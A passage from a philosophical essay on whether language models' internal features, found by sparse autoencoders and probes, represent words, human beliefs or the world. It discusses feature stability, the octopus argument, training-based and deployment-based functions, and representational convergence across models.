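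In a separate test, Korznikov and colleagues constructed artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. Three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, even though they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders as such. That seems right, because a stricter test gives a different result. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders with frozen directions did markedly worse than trained ones when researchers could edit only a limited number of units to produce a specific change in a known circuit.

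### The network's vehicles or the analyst's?

The autoencoder is separate from the network being studied, which matters for theories that base content on function. The network's training shaped its activations to help predict text, while a second training process shaped the autoencoder's units to reconstruct those activations. A unit can derive a function from the network only if it corresponds to something that the network's own training produced and that its later layers use.

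Some evidence suggests that many units don't correspond in this way. A wider autoencoder often replaces one unit with several more specific ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. For example, units for apostrophes in particular contexts may replace a single unit for apostrophes. The more specific units may reflect distinctions that the network makes, but the loss alone can also produce them. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data with exactly two underlying features, for which a randomly constructed autoencoder with 1,000 units has a lower loss than the best autoencoder with two.

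In a related failure called *absorption*, a general unit is inactive where a more specific one is active. One unit for Gemma-2-2B is active for words that begin with S, but not for "short". A separate unit for "short" carries the information about its first letter, and removing that unit sharply lowers the network's score for the correct letter. The autoencoder reduces activity by using one unit instead of two, as in the example of the red square. If we took the S unit to be the network's own vehicle, we would mistake an error in our description for a failure by the network to register the first letter of "short".

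The units also depend on the random numbers, or *seed*, with which training begins. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a unit as reappearing if another autoencoder had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a unit reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs, but many units reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. Removing these unstable units damaged the network's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The instability can be greater in other networks. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which studied networks that solve physics equations, the best-matching units from different seeds had an average cosine of only about 0.35.

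Together, the unstable units cover much the same region of activation space in each run, so they aren't just noise. A simple case shows how different units can cover the same region. The activation (3, 1) consists of 3 parts of (1, 0) and 1 part of (0, 1), but also of 2.6 parts of (0.6, 0.8) and 1.8 parts of (0.8, −0.6). Both descriptions are exact, and nothing in the activation favours either, but how the network uses the activation could. If later units respond to the amount along (1, 0) and ignore the rest, that direction is a good candidate for a vehicle. If they use the whole plane, the plane may be the vehicle, and the directions may be only the analyst's coordinates. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku was like this, because the attention heads used the whole curve of counts and not one feature at a time.

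Agreement between seeds supports the claim that a unit belongs to the network only if there is also evidence that the network uses the unit. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a change to the training method that makes autoencoders agree more closely, but agreement can be an artefact. An earlier method seemed to produce stable units because every run started from the same place. These doubts about agreement matter less to those who regard content as a gloss, since they already allow the analyst's purposes to influence the description.

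### What the units are good for

Peng and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders as a way to find concepts that researchers don't already know to look for. When researchers know which concept interests them, simpler methods usually do better. On 113 classification tasks, a classifier that used an autoencoder's units did no better overall than one that used the activations directly. This is expected, because the units can't contain information that the activations lack. But an autoencoder can supply a list of candidate concepts. Autoencoders have helped researchers find concepts that predict which headlines people click on, as well as concepts that a language model uses when it writes a poem or adds numbers.

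Steering also works better when researchers choose units by their effects. Arad and colleagues found that units with strong input labels rarely also had strong, predictable effects on the output. When they discarded units whose amplification barely promoted the expected words, steering scores improved two- to threefold. Prompting the model to mention a concept still worked better than steering with units.

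The units can also help correct a network. Shi and colleagues describe a classifier that was meant to identify people's professions but had learned to rely on gender, because the two always coincided in its training data. A person read the labels of 67 units that affected the output and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent, whereas removing 55 random units changed nothing. The labels must have been a reasonable guide to what the classifier used. But the edit could succeed even if no single unit was the network's own vehicle, provided the removed units together covered the information about gender.

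The case that a feature represents a particular content is stronger when the feature's causes and effects agree. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trace units from the prompt to the output and hold that each unit gets its meaning from the causal chains it belongs to. In the small model Pythia-70M, they found units that are active on plural nouns and lead to plural verbs. Removing these units from a plural subject, as in "the men in the park", made the model predict a singular verb. They found similar results in two larger models. Pythia-70M also had units that were active on plural nouns but made no difference to the verb. Labelling units by their causes alone would have given both kinds the same label.

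The corresponding units for singular nouns had much less influence. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks nouns as plural and treats singular as the default. If so, the model may handle singular subjects correctly without any state that represents them as singular. The autoencoder still produced units that looked like labels for "singular", and only the interventions showed how little the model relied on them.

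## Whether text-trained models represent the world or only words

A network that processes text has direct access to grammatical number, which is a property of words, but not to the location of a city. A model trained only on text has processed the name "Warsaw" many times, but the city itself has affected the model only through what people wrote. This is the hardest case for causal matching as a basis for content, because whatever the model's states match has to reach them as text.

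In 1990 Stevan Harnad imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never learns what the characters refer to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that the same difficulty arises for networks that compute with vectors instead of symbols.

### The octopus

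Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known modern version of the worry in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow others. Later it breaks the cable and answers A in B's place, with the sort of replies B would have sent.

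A uses "coconut" to talk about coconuts. The octopus has never come across a coconut, and it has no way of connecting the word with one. Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't understand the messages it sends, and that a language model trained only on text is in the same position. Their argument is about understanding language, but it raises a similar challenge about internal states, as Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

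The octopus's words might refer to coconuts even if nothing inside it does. On Saul Kripke's theory, a name refers to a thing because a chain of speakers connects the present use of the name to the occasion when someone first gave the thing that name. Millière and Buckner describe several philosophers who apply this theory to language models, some of whom drop Kripke's requirement that each speaker intend to use the name as the previous one did. If these philosophers are right, "Warsaw" in a model's output refers to Warsaw roughly as it does in a printed timetable. The word refers in the timetable even though the timetable has no internal states, so we can't infer what a model's activations are about from what its words refer to.

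### From things to words to activations

One reply to the octopus argument is that text connects a model to things indirectly. People perceive coconuts and cities and write about them, and training on that writing shapes the model's activations. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also depend on indirect connections. Most of us know of quarks and ancient cities only through books, diagrams and other people's reports. A text-trained model differs from us in that all its connections to things are indirect.

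Williams objects that words often occur without their referents. People mention coconuts when there are none nearby, and they write about past, possible and fictional ones. An activation that matches the word "coconut" may therefore be a very poor guide to whether a coconut is near the writer.

The objection has less force against a feature that tracks where cities are. Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could read the locations of places from the activations of language models such as Llama-2. Suppose, to simplify, that one direction tracks longitude, with a reading of about 2 for a prompt about Paris, 21 for Warsaw and 140 for Tokyo. The reading for Warsaw depends on where the city is, even if the people who wrote about it were elsewhere. If Warsaw had been somewhere else, people would have written different things about its neighbours, climate and trains, and the reading would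 have been different too.

But the distance problem arises again, because a city affects the reading only through the texts. The reading should therefore match where the texts place the city at least as closely as it matches where the city is. Two invented cases distinguish these candidates for what the reading represents. In both, a town lies at 20 degrees east and the model's reading is 25 degrees east.

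- *The atlas.* An old atlas misplaced the town at 25 degrees. Nearly all texts repeat the mistake, and nearly everyone believes it.
- *The novel.* People know where the town is, but most texts that mention it discuss a popular novel that moves it to 25 degrees.

The reading is false in both cases if it is about the town's location, but true in both if it is about how the town's name occurs in text. Causal matching supports the second interpretation, so anyone who thinks the reading is about the town needs something besides causal matching to determine what it is about.

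### What prediction selects for

Function is the usual candidate for what representation requires beyond causal matching, and a network's function most obviously comes from training. During *pre-training*, a model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes that the features of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, that is, facts about which words tend to appear together. This fits the training signal, because predicting a false continuation that was very common in the training text would reduce prediction error just as predicting a true one would.

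Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish such a model's *proximate* function, predicting tokens, from *ultimate* functions that it may serve by doing so. They suggest, tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes select for states that track the world. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a model can save a great deal of capacity by tracking the situation and working out the wording from it. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose board directions helped it to predict legal moves. They expect prediction alone to select for such states only in limited domains, because ordinary text has no fixed rules like those of a board game.

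*What Should Embeddings Embed?* makes part of this idea precise. It shows that the activations of a next-token predictor correspond to *predictive sufficient statistics*, meaning summaries of the text so far that are as useful for prediction as the whole text. Suppose that the text is a record of coin tosses, HHTH, and that every possible bias of the coin was equally likely beforehand. The best estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads is then

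(3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 2/3.

A predictor can discard the order of the tosses and keep only the two counts, 3 heads and 1 tail. Those counts also determine how probable each possible bias of the coin is, so a state that encodes them carries information about the coin's bias as well as the text.

This shows how a predictor can come to track a hidden cause, but it doesn't settle what the predictor's state is about. The counts are facts about the text and the bias is a fact about the coin, but each pair of counts in this example corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities for the bias, so no intervention could change one without changing the other. With cities, the novel can separate facts about the text from facts about the town, and a model that only predicts text about the town does better with 25 than with 20.

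Millière and Buckner call one argument for the sceptical side the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to conclude that, because a model was trained to predict tokens, it does nothing else. A training objective doesn't fully describe the mechanism that training produces. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* makes a narrower claim, about what gave the features their function, so the warning doesn't refute it.

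### What human preferences select for

Chatbots go through a further stage, *post-training*, in which people compare answers and the training favours the answers they prefer. Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main argument on this stage. They imagine judges who rank pairs of answers only by factual accuracy, and a method called direct preference optimisation that adjusts the weights to fit the rankings. For one pair of answers, its loss is

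L = −log σ(β(a − b)),

where a is how much the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability has risen since this stage began, b is the same quantity for the rejected answer, β is a positive constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other lowers the loss from about 0.69 to 0.22.

On their view, this training strengthens internal states because those states carry information about the world that helps the model give true answers. Carrying that information becomes the states' function. In both invented cases, the reading of 25 then misrepresents where the town is.

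However, the town's longitude does not appear in the formula. The formula's only input from outside the model is which answer the judge preferred. In the atlas case, a judge would prefer 25, and the training would push the model away from the truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* therefore holds that fine-tuning redirects a model's features towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's annotations of the model's answers. On this view, the reading is true in the atlas case and false in the case of the novel. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, makes a related objection that a language model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters. Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics became credible through its application to animals that evolution selected for activities such as feeding and fleeing, and that it explains much less about systems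 selected for producing suitable language.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that judges usually prefer an answer because it is true and they have checked it, so the fact shapes the weights through the judges' beliefs and rankings. But the frog's visual system has the same kind of history, in which flies affected selection by way of small dark moving things. Someone who follows Millikan and looks for what made the response succeed must still decide whether an answer succeeds by being true or by pleasing the judge. I can't find anything in the training itself that settles this. It would be easier to settle for a model whose training checked its answers without relying on anyone's opinion, for example by running a program it had written.

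Grindrod raised a different objection in 2024, arguing that pre-training produces most of what is impressive about language models, so it would be odd if a relatively minor later procedure made the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content is separate from performing impressively, since many simple organisms have contentful states and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without them. This seems right, because a small change in training can introduce a new standard of success even if it adds little ability.

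Their view also implies, surprisingly, that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world. CLIP receives images, but it is trained only to match them with captions, so they doubt that its states represent anything beyond what matching requires. SayCan connects a language model to a robot but doesn't train the model on the results of the robot's actions, so the connection adds nothing to what the model represents. In a later essay on their paper, they contrast these systems with newer robot models whose training links perception and action to success. Some states in such a model persist because they help it change the world in the right way, which makes it a better candidate than a chatbot for having content that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

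### Functions from designers and users

If training history fixes content, two identical networks can differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine one model that goes through pre-training and then training on human preferences, and another that goes through only pre-training but happens to end up with the same weights. The two models give the same answers to everything. Yet on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the states that gained their content from human preferences in the first model lack that content in the second, just as Swampman's states lack content.

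*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes an alternative to "etiological" functions, which come from a thing's history. An AI system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, whatever its training rewarded. A component has the function of doing whatever it does to help the system perform its deployment function. If our direction helps a chatbot answer geography questions by carrying information about where cities are, it represents where they are. The reading of 25 is false in both cases, and the two models with the same weights have the same content as long as people use them for the same purpose.

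One objection is that engineers can't have intended a direction to track longitude, because they didn't know the direction existed. The paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals helped it do so. People can therefore give a component a function without knowing that the component exists.

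The proposal suits researchers who study a network to find and fix its failures, because they want to know whether it does the job people now use it for, and its training may have rewarded something else. But the proposal also implies that content changes when the use changes. Suppose someone deploys the same model to write sequels to the novel. A reading of 25 now helps the model do its job, so the direction presumably represents where the town is in the story, although nothing in the network has changed. A deflationist such as Egan would accept this, since on her view content depends partly on what we want to explain. It is less attractive to anyone who hoped to learn what the network's states are about apart from our purposes, which is what Harnad asked for.

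### Using a map of the world

Williams considers whether the relations between a model's states could provide what individual states lack. Researchers using probes have found many structural correspondences. For example, Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the similarities between a model's activations for colour words roughly match the similarities between the colours themselves. As with place cells, such a correspondence gives a state content only if the system uses it.

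Training on text makes it harder to establish that a model represents the world, because the statistics of language also reflect the world. For example, people use "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that depend partly on what those colours look like. A model could rely entirely on these patterns, and its activations would still resemble the space of colours as a side effect.

Williams divides exploitation into two questions. One, *causal sensitivity*, is whether later processing responds to the relation between activations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found some evidence that it does. When a model named the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector to the activation, which moved the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers added the same vector while the model processed other countries, and it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". It often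 raised the rank of the right city without making it the top answer, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

To apply *success relevance*, we look for the correspondence that explains why the model does well, which depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard. A model that continues "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams determines the task from the model's training, and concludes that a purely pre-trained model has the task of prediction, while tuning on human preferences can add the task of giving true answers.

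Even a model whose task is prediction could use a map of the world as an intermediate step. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start with the correct locations and then adjust them to fit the writer's mistakes. Williams therefore proposes changing the activations in one layer in two ways, to match the real structure more closely and to match the word statistics more closely, and comparing how much each change improves performance. For our town, researchers would push the reading towards 20 and, separately, make the activation fit the way the name occurs in text.

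Chen and colleagues have done part of this. They pushed the activations of two language models away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards those values helped only slightly. Williams notes two limitations. Chen and colleagues measured whether the models' answers were true, but both models had only been pre-trained, so on Williams's account the right measure was how probable the answers were as text. They also didn't test the rival correspondence with word statistics.

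More generally, researchers have to decide what counts as success before running the comparison. For a model tuned on human preferences, they could score answers against the facts or against the judges' beliefs, and in the atlas case the two scores would favour opposite changes. The experiment can show which structure helps with a given task, but not which task to use. *Representation in large language models* also questions the link between representation and success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto.

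Applied to a reading of 25 for a town at 20, the views compare as follows:

| View | What the reading is about | The atlas | The novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière, after tuning for accuracy | where the town is | false | false |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, before fine-tuning | how words occur together | true | true |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, after fine-tuning | where people believe the town is | true | false |
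| *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, in a chatbot for geography | where the town is | false | false |
| Williams | the structure whose match explains success at the task | open | open |

### Do models agree because they share a world?

Another argument that text-trained models represent the world compares different models. The *platonic representation hypothesis*, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that as networks get larger and better, they organise their activations in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from text and others from images. They suggest that this happens because all the data reflect the same reality, and capable models are converging on its structure.

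To measure this, researchers give two models matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions. For each pair of inputs i and j, they compute how similar the first model's activations are, K₁(i, j), and how similar the second model's are, K₂(i, j). The models are *aligned* to the extent that K₁ and K₂ agree. For example, alignment is higher if both models have similar activations for a dog and a wolf and very different activations for a dog and a lorry. The two models can have entirely different units, because the comparison uses only relations between activations within each model.

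Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the usual similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the networks, whether or not the networks have more in common. They correct for this by randomly reassigning one model's activations to different inputs, so that any remaining agreement is accidental. Repeating this many times shows what score two unrelated networks of that size would get. If a real pair scored 0.40 and shuffled pairs typically scored 0.35, most of the apparent agreement would be an effect of size.

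After the correction, the convergence on measures of overall structure largely disappeared. Models trained on different kinds of data still showed substantial agreement on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this more modest claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* qualified this finding by comparing 204 pairs of models. Both local and global structure showed clear alignment under a loose standard of agreement. Both alignments weakened as the standard became stricter, and under strict standards significant global alignment was rarer than significant local alignment.

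Even perfect alignment wouldn't tell us what the models represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment is a form of covariance and so inherits the disjunction problem. It can show that two models organise their inputs in the same way, but it can't establish why a state has one content rather than another, or when the state is in error. In the atlas case, two models trained on different collections of text would both place the town at 25, but the common cause of their agreement would be the atlas.

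Agreement between a text model and an image model is somewhat better evidence that the world has shaped both, since a photograph of a dog doesn't depend on how people use the word "dog". But this agreement doesn't show whether the models' states are about dogs, pictures of dogs or typical captions. Landau and Keren think a stronger version of the hypothesis would require examining what the shared structure does when a model performs a particular task.

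### From a representation to a mind

Even if the direction represents where cities are, that does not imply that the model understands geography. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare such states to cells in the visual cortex, which may represent edges without knowing anything about them. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that, conversely, a system could have understanding without any states directed at the world.

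*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) examines which abilities we can infer from a representation. In a hypothetical case, two systems have the same correct map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can find the shortest path between any two places, including paths the mapmaker never considered. Each system then receives a full report on a new environment, listing which of the 15 possible connections between its six places exist. One system records the report as a new map, but the other keeps its old map because it has no procedure for making another.

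Questions about the old map could not have revealed this difference, because the two systems answer all of them in the same way. So if a model can represent something and reason with it, that is good evidence that it will answer further questions of the same kind, but it doesn't settle whether the model could form a comparable representation of something new. Wu applies this to Othello-GPT, which the computer scientist Andrew Ng has cited as evidence that language models understand the world to some extent. The experiments support the claim that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, but they leave open whether the trained network could work out the board of an unfamiliar game. A training procedure produced the directions for the board, and a model without that procedure may be unable to form comparable ones for a new game.

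Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that meet the main philosophical conditions for representation, and they reject the octopus-style argument that training on text rules this out. They are more cautious about whether the models have beliefs and desires, which must also work together to produce action. For example, someone who believes that Warsaw is east of Paris and wants to get there from Paris will take an eastbound train. They find that language models' behaviour in games suggests this kind of planning, but they don't consider the evidence decisive.

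The main difficulty, Millière and Buckner report, is that models often give different answers when someone rewords the question. If a model puts the town at 20 degrees under one wording and at 25 under another, we may be able to trace each answer to a reading on the same direction. Each reading could then represent a location, and at least one would be wrong, even if the model has no single belief about where the town is. David Chalmers has proposed that researchers look instead for "generalised propositional attitudes", states that resemble beliefs and desires in some ways but needn't have all the features of human ones. Other philosophers, such as Cappelen and Dever, start from what the model does. They argue that if we can truly say it answered a question, we are entitled to say it has the beliefs and intentions that answering involves, without finding any particular direction in its activations.
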